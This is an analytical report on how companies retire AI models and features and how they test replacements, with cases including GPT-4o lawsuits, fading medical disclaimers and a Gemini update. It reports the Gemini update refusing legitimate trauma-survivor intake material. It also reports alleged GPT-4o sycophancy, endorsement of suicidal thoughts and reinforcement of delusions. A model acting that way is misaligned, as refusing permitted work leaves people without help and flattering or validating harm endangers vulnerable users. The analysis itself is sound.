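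Some of a protection's value doesn't show up in how often it is triggered. People who know that a chatbot refuses to help with something may not bother to ask, and they may start asking once the refusal is gone. A person who learns from one warning that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin has no reason to ask again, so an effective warning can reduce how often it appears. Emergencies also cluster, so advice about a contaminated water supply might go unused for three years before a whole city needs it in one afternoon.

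A warning that rarely triggers is probably failing if the danger is common. If the company searches its conversations and finds 4,000 paracetamol overdoses, a warning that appeared in 40 of them missed 99 percent, and the company should repair or replace it. Removing a warning without a replacement makes sense when the danger has gone, when another protection catches the same cases, or when so many triggers are false that people have stopped reading it. To tell these situations apart, the company has to count how often the danger occurs separately from how often the warning triggers.

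### Amazon's Echo option

On 28 March 2025 Amazon withdrew a privacy setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" from its Echo smart speakers. An Echo normally sends the sound of a command to Amazon's servers, but with this setting on, the speaker turned the command into text itself and the sound stayed in the house. Amazon emailed customers who had used the setting to tell them it was ending. It said that less than 0.03 percent of customers used it, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

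Few customers could have used the setting, because it worked on only three devices and only for customers in the United States who had set the device to English. If 3 percent of Amazon's customers met those conditions, up to 1 percent of them used it. Amazon did not publish the proportion who met the conditions or its number of customers. For every 100 million customers, 0.03 percent is 30,000 people.

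The setting protected less than its name suggests. Jennifer Tuohy, who covers smart homes for The Verge, explained in NPR's *Amazon smart speakers disable a privacy setting that allowed local storage* (2025) that the speaker still sent Amazon a transcript of each command. If someone asked about an embarrassing symptom, Amazon received the question whether or not the setting was on. The setting withheld the audio, which can reveal who is speaking and who else is in the room.

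Amazon moved these customers to another setting, "Don't save recordings", which deletes the audio after Amazon has processed it. This is a reasonable substitute for people who worried that Amazon would keep their recordings, though Washington University in St. Louis pointed out that it disables Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking. People who did not want the audio to leave the house got no substitute. They could unplug the speaker, but that would be a serious loss for someone who cannot reach a light switch and controls the lights by voice.

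Any one recording is unlikely to hurt anybody, so the expected loss was probably small for most customers, but it was not zero. KIRO 7's *Amazon drops ‘Do Not Send Voice Recordings’ setting with AI upgrade* mentioned Amazon's $25 million settlement in 2023 among the privacy concerns about smart speakers.

Tuohy said the main reason Amazon gave was low use. Amazon also said that Alexa+, the new version of its assistant, relies on generative AI that runs on Amazon's servers. That is a better argument, but it does not explain why customers who were content with the old assistant had to lose the setting too. Tuohy would have preferred Amazon to offer the setting on more devices, which would presumably also have raised its use.

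### Medical disclaimers

Many AI models have largely stopped telling people that they are not doctors. In early 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked 17 language models 500 common medical questions, three times each. They searched the answers for disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent for models released in 2022 to 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

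The 2022 figure is a weak baseline because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included disclaimers in 80.7 percent of its answers on mental health but only 0.3 percent of those on the safety of medicines, where a wrong answer could quickly hurt somebody. People asking about drug interactions were therefore already getting almost no disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their own results. Of the four models from that year, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 27 percent of mammograms, 69 percent of chest X-rays and 26 percent of skin images. Even with the other three near zero, the average across the four models is about 10 percent.

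The study is good evidence that newer models had lost a behaviour, at least for written questions, but it does not show that any company removed disclaimers because of telemetry. Sharma and colleagues write that they cannot tie the decline to particular updates, since companies do not publish how these safety features work. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, suggested a commercial motive in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, because fewer disclaimers make people less worried about false advice and so increase usage. This is an informed guess, and the disclaimers could also have disappeared without anyone deciding to remove them, if companies trained models on highly rated answers and people disliked reading the same caveat every time.

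The more recent *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) found no clear pattern in the use of disclaimers from one generation of models to the next. It collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about mental health treatment, and about 11 percent contained a disclaimer. Twenty-one of the models gave one in fewer than 2 percent of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91 percent.

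The 11 percent does not show a recovery from 0.97 percent, because the questions were different. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in four-fifths of its answers to Sharma and colleagues' mental health questions, but in at most a quarter of its answers to Flathers and colleagues' questions. Image tests have the same problem. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which tested models on hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy, found disclaimers in 96.9 percent of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues had found none when they showed mammograms to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. To find out whether a new model has lost a warning, a company has to put the same questions to the old model and the new one.

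### Does the missing disclaimer matter?

Many answers without a disclaimer still advise the reader to see a doctor. Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count this advice as a disclaimer. Flathers and colleagues found it in 85 percent of answers overall and 95 percent of answers to patients and caregivers. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because in their validation sample human readers found such advice in 74 percent of answers, while the model used for the count flagged it in 85 percent.

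*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 227 real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms. The researchers put the questions to four models in July 2025, and 97 percent of the answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. The advice was stronger for urgent cases. Grok 3, which had given no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' study, clearly told patients to get medical help in 89 percent of its answers.

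"See a doctor today" probably protects readers better than "I am not a doctor", because it tells them what to do and can vary with the danger. Disclaimers do not always vary with it. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so a reader could not have used the disclaimer to tell a safe answer from a dangerous one.

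There is little direct evidence on whether disclaimers change what people do. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice with either no disclaimer or one in small print, in bold or in a banner. Placement made no significant difference to how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. One participant trusted the information more because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The study is a weak test because its question may not have measured influence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, and at 3.26 when it was in a banner.

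An invented example shows what a company would need to find out about a disclaimer. Suppose that one percent of a million answers about medicines are dangerously wrong, and that a quarter of the people who receive those 10,000 answers would act on them. If a disclaimer persuades 2 percent of these 2,500 people to check first, it protects 50. Reading it takes a million people two seconds each, or 556 hours in total. That is about 11 hours for every dangerous mistake avoided, which seems worthwhile. But if the answers already advise people to see a doctor, the disclaimer would be one more sentence that people learn to skip. It might then persuade only 0.2 percent to check first, which would raise the reading time to 111 hours for every mistake avoided.

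### The case for retirement

Companies have much better reasons than low usage for retiring models, and the first is cost. Suppose the old label reader costs $200,000 a month to run. Retiring it would cause 200 failed uses a month, so the company is paying $1,000 to prevent each failure. That may be worth paying to prevent a dangerous mistake about a medicine, but hardly anyone would pay it to preserve a favourite writing style.

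Keeping an old feature running also takes effort away from work that would help other people. Engineers who spend a month keeping the old label reader compatible with a new phone app cannot spend that month improving how the new model reads labels, which might help ten times as many blind users. Amazon made a similar argument about the Echo when it said it was focusing on the privacy tools that customers "use most". The people who would have benefited from the other work are as real as those who depend on the old feature, but they rarely know what they missed, so they don't start petitions.

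Security gets harder with every model that stays available. When someone finds a way around one model's safeguards, the company has to check whether it works on each of the others and fix those that are vulnerable. An old model that few engineers still understand may become the easiest to attack. Usage totals can hide this danger too, since a few people using an old model to write malicious software would be as hard to spot as a few who need it to speak.

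### Harms attributed to GPT-4o

An old model can also be dangerous to the people most attached to it, and OpenAI faces many lawsuits alleging this about GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised their son on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

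In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o.

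Some suits allege harm to people who were not using the model. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after spending hundreds of hours with GPT-4o, which allegedly reinforced his belief that his family was trying to kill him. A federal suit over his death is proceeding alongside a state case over his mother's, according to the Daily Journal. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), a woman sued in April 2026, alleging that her former boyfriend had used GPT-4o to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family and clients.

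OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Its November 2025 court filing called the death a tragedy and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). If that count is right, a safety behaviour triggered repeatedly without preventing the death. Trigger counts can overstate as well as understate how much a safety behaviour protects people.

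The claims remain allegations. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the judge in the coordinated cases was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI and private plaintiffs filed four more. The states' complaints extend well beyond GPT-4o to children's data and OpenAI's claims about safety. They cite some models' sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make people dependent.

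OpenAI has accepted parts of this criticism. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o about a week after its release because the update had made the model, in OpenAI's words, "overly supportive but disingenuous" (Lawdragon, 2026). In February 2026, a week before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Altman said on a podcast that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" (Quiroz-Gutierrez). He did not mention the retirement. By then, OpenAI had added safeguards to its newer models to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of attachment some people had formed with GPT-4o.

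The lawsuits cannot show how often GPT-4o harmed people, because they include only those who sued. Raine and Soelberg died while GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default and hundreds of millions of people had access to it. By January 2026 it had far fewer users, and OpenAI was sending many sensitive messages to other models. Keeping it would probably have caused less total harm than before, although the people still choosing it may have been more vulnerable than the average user.

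A company should subtract the harm retirement would prevent from the harm it would cause. In the label reader example, retirement would cause an expected loss of 200,000 units a month. Suppose that keeping the old model would lead to one more death a year than moving its users to a newer one, and that the person would otherwise have lived another forty years. Retirement would then prevent a loss of about 175,000 units a month, nearly as much as it would cause. With two such deaths a year, the company should retire the model even though some blind users would have no substitute.

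For GPT-4o, the two kinds of harm may have fallen on the same people. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that socially isolated or neurodivergent users could benefit from practising with a friendly chatbot, and that some people losing GPT-4o might grieve as they would for a friend. Other users built imitations of it through the API. An imitation might lack the safeguards OpenAI had put around the original in ChatGPT, so retirement may have left a few of the most attached users less protected.

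### When every feature has a defender

A sceptic could object that this reasoning would stop companies from ever retiring anything, since every feature has somebody who loves it. Expected loss is also easy to abuse, because nobody can check a very small probability. If a user claims that losing a favourite font carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected harm is about 2 units, twice that of a failed email. Companies need a way to reject this kind of claim without also rejecting that of the woman with slurred speech.

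One reply is for the company to set a *severity threshold*, giving special weight only to uses whose failure could plausibly cause serious harm, such as an injury, the loss of someone's main way of communicating or a missed court deadline. It can ask for an example of the task and try it on the new model, which would quickly rule out the font. People will learn which words get attention, as the organisers of the Standard voice petition did, so the company has to judge whether the task fails rather than how the person describes it. A threshold also leaves out small harms that affect a great many people, so the company still needs to add those up.

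A company could instead promise a *required substitute*, which would let it retire anything once the users known to depend on it have something else that works. This is the fairest rule for accessibility features, because the company can stop maintaining old software without leaving anybody unable to speak or read. It works badly when someone needs one particular model. A researcher checking an old result needs the original snapshot, and someone who loves GPT-4o may accept nothing else. Without a time limit, either could block a retirement forever.

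A *cap on cost* prevents that. The company decides in advance how much it will spend to avoid a given harm, and it retires the model if keeping it would cost more. The cap should take account of cheaper ways to meet the same need. The company in the example could pay people to read labels over a video call. At $10 a call, all 500 readings would cost $5,000 a month, a fortieth of the cost of keeping the old model. This would work only if blind users were willing to show their medicines to a stranger and the service was staffed overnight.

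## Testing whether the replacement keeps the behaviour

A company that promises a substitute to people who depend on the original has to check that it works for them, and an average score will not show whether it does. Suppose that making slurred speech readable accounts for 0.1 percent of a service's conversations, and that the old model succeeds at it 90 percent of the time and the new one 40 percent. That 50-point drop lowers the overall success rate by only 0.05 points. If the new model is one point better at everything else, the overall rate still rises by about 0.95 points, which the company would report as an improvement.

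A larger general test hardly helps. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations with a success rate near 90 percent, chance typically moves the score by about 0.3 points, six times the size of the drop. About ten of those conversations would involve slurred speech, which would be plenty if the company scored them separately, because a model that succeeds in 40 percent of such conversations has a 0.2 percent chance of getting nine or more out of ten right.

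### Negative flips

Researchers call a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. To find negative flips, a tester needs an *item-level comparison*, which means giving both models the same cases and comparing the results one case at a time. An invented test of 1,000 cases might come out like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 850 | 50 |
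| Old model wrong | 70 | 30 |

On 1,000 cases, the old model scores 90 percent and the new one 92 percent, because the new model gains 70 correct answers and loses 50. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the *negative flip rate* as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. Here it is 50 out of 900, or 5.6 percent. Dividing by all 1,000 cases would give 5 percent, so readers may want to check which denominator a published rate uses.

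Sheng and Lu give examples from the update of Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, both small open-weight models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old model gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and the new one chose the howler monkey. In a maths problem, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The old model correctly calculated that the students pay a total of $7,425 a week. The new model answered $2,925, which is the total for Saturday and only one weekday.

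Such losses were common in the five updates for which Sheng and Lu report full results. The old models had solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming problems, and each new model failed on 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8 percent of them.

Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which cases would flip, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far the update shifted the probabilities of particular words. No signal worked best for every task and every update. A company therefore can't rely on these signals to find the regressions that matter and still needs real cases with known answers.

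### Large changes behind small gains

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) put 2,000 exam-style questions to the old and new versions of two small open-weight models, asking each question ten times. A question counted as changed only if its score moved by more than random variation would normally explain. Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher overall than Qwen2.5. It did reliably better on 15.3 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 12.7 percent. Among the questions that changed, the median shift was nine of the ten answers.

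The losses were concentrated in particular subjects. Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall than Llama 3 but did worse in physics. A law clinic that upgraded to Qwen3 because of its higher average would have got a model that was worse at law.

The exact counts are uncertain. For Llama 3.1, Cacioli reports that 10.3 percent of the 2,000 questions got worse, which is 206, but elsewhere gives the number as 270. When Cacioli randomly shuffled the version labels, chance could produce as many regressions as Qwen3 showed, though not as many as Llama 3.1 did. But a question rarely goes from nine right answers in ten to none by chance. It is unclear whether the results carry over to the much larger models that companies sell, since the tested models had only about 8 billion parameters.

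*Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual check of commercial models, also found uneven changes. Across several versions of Anthropic's Claude, database and login functions stayed stable, while tasks that required data in a strict format often broke. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python. A database function from the same model passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The study suggests this may reflect an unannounced change to Anthropic's systems, but it could also be ordinary variation between two runs.

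### Running a test

The company should first list the behaviours the replacement must keep, using its conversation samples, user interviews and panels of disabled people. It also has to define success for each one. For the woman with slurred speech, a successful reply might have to keep the same medicine, dose and time of day, with no credit for elegant wording.

The list should include protections, such as telling someone who has taken too much paracetamol to go to hospital. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests testing these by measuring the share of test requests on which two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. This would show whether a new model had started refusing requests that the old one answered. It would miss cases where both models answer but the new one gets the dose wrong,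 so the company also has to score the content of the answers.

People who depend on the model should help collect the test cases. The woman could record fifty things she has needed to tell her pharmacist and explain each one, because only she can reliably explain what she meant. A language model asked to invent examples of slurred speech would probably produce tidy misspellings that are much easier to interpret than real slurred speech.

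Testing only on cases the old model handled well can make an equally good replacement look worse. Suppose a company's old model gets each of 100 sentences right 80 percent of the time. The company runs it once, keeps the 80 or so sentences it got right, and tests a new model that is exactly as good on those. The new model gets about 64 right, so it appears to have a negative flip rate of 20 percent even though it is no worse than the old one. The company can avoid this mistake by keeping all 100 sentences and running both models on them several times. Comparing the old model's runs with each other would also show how many flips to expect from chance.

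Repeated runs also make the comparison more reliable. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, a test that ran each question once missed 42 percent of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would be enough. That may be true for exam questions, but a dangerous error that occurs in one run in ten has only a 27 percent chance of appearing at least once in three runs.

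Both models should run with the instructions, safety settings and app that people use. The people who judge the replies should not know which model wrote them. The woman can judge whether a reply says what she meant, and a pharmacist can judge whether it is clear. The replies don't have to match word for word. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends looking for specific failures, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, and rerunning a fixed set of cases whenever the model, its instructions or its source documents change.

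Before anybody sees the results, the company should set a *stopping rule*, which specifies the result that would halt the retirement. It could borrow one from research on training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how some researchers train a new model on the condition that its negative flip rate stays at zero or below a fixed cap. The company could set a cap of zero for changed doses and a looser one, perhaps 2 percent, for clumsy but harmless sentences.

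### How many trials are enough?

The formula behind the rule of three also works in reverse. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure when a model fails with probability p, the tester needs n independent trials, where

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

With a failure rate of 1 percent, n is 299.

| True failure rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
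| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Whether 299 trials are enough depends on how often people use the model. The woman dictates twenty times a day, so a model that failed 1 percent of the time would change her meaning about once every five days. At 0.1 percent, it would do so about once every fifty days, but the company would need ten times as many trials for the same chance of catching the problem.

The trials also have to be varied. Running her fifty recordings six times each gives 300 trials, but if no recording contains the word "fifteen", they can't show whether the new model misunderstands the way she says it. New recordings are more useful than repeats, though there is a limit to how many the company can ask one person to make.

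A rule that allows no failures is easier to pass with fewer trials, so the company should fix the number of trials in advance. The rule can also block a good replacement. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. When that happens, the company should check how often the old model failed on the same recordings, because keeping the old model isn't safe either if it also changes doses.

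Computing is a minor part of the cost. Google charges $20 per million output tokens for both Gemini 4 Argon and its replacement, Carbon, according to Releasebot. If each reply used 1,000 tokens, including thinking, the output from 300 trials on each model would cost $12 in total. Recording the sentences and judging the 600 replies might take several people a few days.

### Crisis detection and advice in GPT-4o's successors

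Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, the reasoning model o4-mini and the small GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, each with ten messages from an imaginary user. The researchers ran every scenario five times on each model, which produced 2,100 replies. A program called EmpathyC then used a language model to score each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Three of those qualities, and the weighted average of all six, were:

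| Quality | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted average of all six | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

Empathy did not differ significantly between the models. Crisis detection improved, but advice safety, which covers avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical matters to clinicians, got worse. The weighted average barely changed, and a difference that large would arise 58 percent of the time even if the models were equally good. A company that checked only the average would have missed both changes.

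Averages over a whole conversation also hid the most dangerous moments. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged 6.76 for crisis detection over the conversation but only 3.6 in its second and third replies. It missed the crisis at that stage in two of the five runs, so a tester who ran the scenario once would have had a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. GPT-5-mini averaged at least 7.8 for crisis detection at every point in the conversation. In the scenario about panic attacks, however, GPT-5-mini averaged 7.64 for advice safety, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini would probably protect some people in crisis and expose others to less safe advice.

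The study has several weaknesses as evidence about the real retirement. The paper discloses that Michael Keeman founded the company that makes EmpathyC, and no human experts had checked the program's scores. The imaginary users sent the same next message whatever the model had just said, but a real teenager might have stopped replying. The people who lost GPT-4o in February 2026 were paying customers, and OpenAI was offering them the larger GPT-5.2, so GPT-5-mini was not the natural replacement for most of them.

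The statistics are also weaker than they look. The tests treated each model's 70 conversations as independent, but they came from 14 scripts, each run five times, so the tests understate the uncertainty. Median empathy scores were 9 out of 10 for all three models, which left little room for a better model to score higher.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety for a loss of empathy. That goes beyond their data, because they did not survey users, and the people whose #keep4o posts Wu studied gave continuity, style and several other reasons for keeping GPT-4o. Keeman and Keeman's recommendation that companies test psychological safety before retiring a model is much better supported. OpenAI could run the same scenarios on the actual replacement and have clinicians score a sample of the replies.

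### The Gemini 2.5 Pro update of May 2025

On 6 May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) promoted its coding ability, including its first place on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two web apps, and mentioned near the end that the previous version, 03-25, now pointed to the new one, 05-06, and that "no action is required". Developers who had requested gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 by name, expecting a fixed snapshot, would get a different model.

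Jack Darcy, a developer in Brisbane, was building apps that help survivors of sexual violence record their experiences and turn them into structured reports for legal use. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reports that after the update, the model refused this material even though Darcy had set Google's content filters to allow it. Darcy said that therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the apps, and that some had got stuck partway through intake interviews. Another developer's app, InnerPiece, for people with post-traumatic stress disorder or a history of abuse, reportedly began telling users that their experiences were too explicit.

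A post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, describes the same kind of app and the same refusals "even with every filter disabled". Its author had been negotiating a monthly contract with Google worth at least $10,000 and had contacts inside the company, but got no warning.

These accounts come from developers, who did not publish a set of test cases. Google confirmed that it knew of Darcy's report but did not explain the cause, which could have been the model's training, a fault in the filter settings or a deliberate change of policy. If the reports are accurate, Google could have caught the problem by writing ten fictional accounts of assault and running them through both versions with the filters off. Several refusals from only the new model would have been a clear warning.

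Another forum user pointed out in reply that the new model was an experimental preview, not intended for production use. This is a fair criticism of anyone who puts a preview into a service for people in distress. Still, Google had been charging for the March preview since 4 April and did not release a stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro until 17 June, so developers who needed that model in May could use only previews.

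### When an old name leads to a new model

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) says that redirecting calls to a new model is worse than shutting the old one down, because a redirect produces no error. Tools that track only errors and response times will not detect the switch. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, gives the example of a travel assistant that has always listed non-stop flights first, as instructed. After a quiet update, it sometimes fails to follow the instruction, and the company finds out weeks later from falling customer satisfaction.

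For most apps a redirect is probably still better than an error. People using a recipe app would rather get a slightly different recipe than none. But the woman with slurred speech might be safer with the error, because she would know to ask someone for help. If the new model changed "fifteen" to "fifty", neither she nor her pharmacist might notice.

A redirect also makes records less reliable. The name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 pointed to three different models in twelve weeks: the original from 4 April, the new preview from 6 May and the stable version from 26 June. If a researcher reported the name but not the dates, readers could not tell which model produced the results.

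On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google's *model versions*. But on the Gemini API, Google now sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The new model rejects some settings that the old one accepted, so programs that use those settings fail visibly, while others keep running on a model that may not have been tested for their purpose.

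Developers can easily miss announcements. Willison (2025), a developer who follows these releases closely, rushed out software to support the new Gemini name in May 2025 before reading the line about the redirect at the end of Google's post. Developers can instead have their programs check which model answered. In the forum thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a developer did this by reading the "modelVersion" field that Google includes in each raw response. A medical app could pause and alert its staff whenever that field changes.

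This check detects a new name but not a change in behaviour under the same name. To detect such a change, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends canary cases, a few requests that reveal a model's characteristic behaviour. Every morning, the speech app could submit one of the woman's recordings about a dose and compare the reply with what she meant.

Customers can run a full comparison only while both models are available. Google began rerouting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash 36 days after it released 3.8 Flash, so developers had that long to run their cases on both and save the old model's answers. In May 2025, Google announced the redirect on the same day it released the new model.

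## Giving notice and switching off

The time customers have to test a replacement depends on how much notice they get. Before retiring a finished model, OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice and Anthropic promises at least 60 days. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT got 15 days.

### What companies promise

| Service | Minimum notice | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, generally available models | 6 months | 92 days for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 |
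| OpenAI API, specialised variants and image models | 3 months | 92 days for gpt-image-2 |
| OpenAI API, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | 88 days for gpt-5.5-cyber-preview |
| Anthropic API | 60 days | 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| ChatGPT | Not covered by the API policy | 15 days for GPT-4o, 30 for GPT-4.5, 90 for o3 |

A *generally available* model is one that a company has released for regular use rather than as a preview.

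OpenAI gave less than its own minimum notice for GPT-4o. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would leave the API on 14 January 2027. OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline when safety or compliance requires one, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that it gave no reason for this one. The last few weeks of the notice period fall over Christmas and New Year, when many engineers are away.

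In autumn 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice before retiring a model, except for the Claude 1 models, for which the minimum was 60 days "due to their limited usage", according to an older version of its deprecations page. It gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025 but only 76 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that August, and the minimum for every public model is now 60 days. The old exception made financial sense because a little-used model costs the most per request, but it gave the shortest notice on the models whose remaining users were probably the hardest to reach.

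Short notice does little harm to most ChatGPT users, who can pick another model in seconds. The woman with slurred speech would have to find out whether the new model understands her and look for something else if it doesn't. She has no engineers to do this for her, yet ChatGPT users have sometimes had much less notice than developers.

OpenAI also gave too little information to people who hoped to keep using ChatGPT's GPT-4o through the API. On 29 January 2026 it wrote that there were no changes in the API "at this time". But it had told developers the previous November that chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name for the version used in ChatGPT, would shut down on 17 February, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. According to Wu, OpenAI had still not released a fixed snapshot of that version by August 2026, and the newest GPT-4o snapshot was an earlier version from November 2024.

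### Developers who move too late

The best evidence on whether notice works comes from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a program) that mentioned a retired model along with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate". Kim found 22,555 commits from 2024 to September 2026 and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of those, 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down.

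Two researchers independently read 300 of the matched commits and judged that 62 percent were real moves away from a retired model. The others included updates to lists of models and unrelated changes that mentioned the model's name. False matches were more common among commits made before a shutdown. Kim adjusted for this, which raised the estimated share of moves made after the shutdown from 72 to 82 percent.

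Many of the developers who were late presumably either did not know about the shutdown or put off a small job. Lack of time was probably not the main reason, since an app that only sent prompts to a model typically needed six new lines of code. Popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones, and 85 projects that had been through two or more retirements were late as often at the later ones as at the earlier ones.

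Kim also compared retirements with different notice periods. The shares below are raw, without the adjustment for false matches, and the last column pools the retirements in each row:

| Notice | What the company retired | Commits | Range of late shares | Pooled late share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 114 days | Six groups of Anthropic models | 1,756 | 79–98% | 86% |
| 179 to 234 days | Five groups of OpenAI models | 369 | 59–97% | 78% |
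| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 217 | 14% | 14% |

The one-year notice looks far better than the others, but it is a single, unusual case. It was for the Assistants API, a service for building assistants, so developers had to rewrite their programs rather than change a model's name. That may have encouraged them to plan. They also had more warning than the table shows, because OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would end the service in 2026.

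Without that case, the benefit of longer notice is modest. Average notice in the second row is about three times as long as in the first, yet the late share falls only from 86 to 78 percent. The ratio of late to timely moves falls by a little over 40 percent, from about 6.2 to 3.5. Kim's statistical model gives a much larger drop, about three-quarters when notice becomes 2.7 times as long. The Assistants API probably accounts for much of the difference. A company that extends its notice from two months to six should therefore not expect most of its customers to move in time.

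A late commit does not always mean something had broken. Among the real moves after a shutdown, the two researchers classed 40 percent as repairs to a working product, 45 percent as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14 percent as tidying up. Combined with the 82 percent, this suggests that about a third of all moves repaired something that had stopped working. Kim's description of the late movers as people whose applications "had started failing" is too strong.

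The search may also have over-represented developers who switched models late. One of its terms was "model_not_found", an error that appears only after a model is gone, while a developer who upgraded early for a better model might never have written "deprecated". On the other hand, the search could not find projects that broke and nobody repaired. It also did not cover companies' private code, so it is weak evidence about a hospital or bank with engineers on call.

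### Errors that nobody sees

A failure is easiest to notice when it produces an error message. One developer in Kim's study reported that every sales email their program tried to draft had failed with error 404, meaning "not found".

Changing the model's name does not always fix the program, because the new model may reject some of the old settings. About 7.5 percent of the matched commits mentioned changes to settings.

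A *silent failure* is worse. Developers often write code that catches errors so that an app doesn't crash, and that code can hide the model's removal. Kim's two researchers found silent failures in 14 of 180 real moves, or 8 percent. Some apps returned nothing or switched to made-up demonstration data. One app for identifying dog breeds always answered "Golden Retriever". In another, the AI analysis had been failing for weeks before anybody noticed. The true rate is probably higher, since the data can't include failures that nobody has found.

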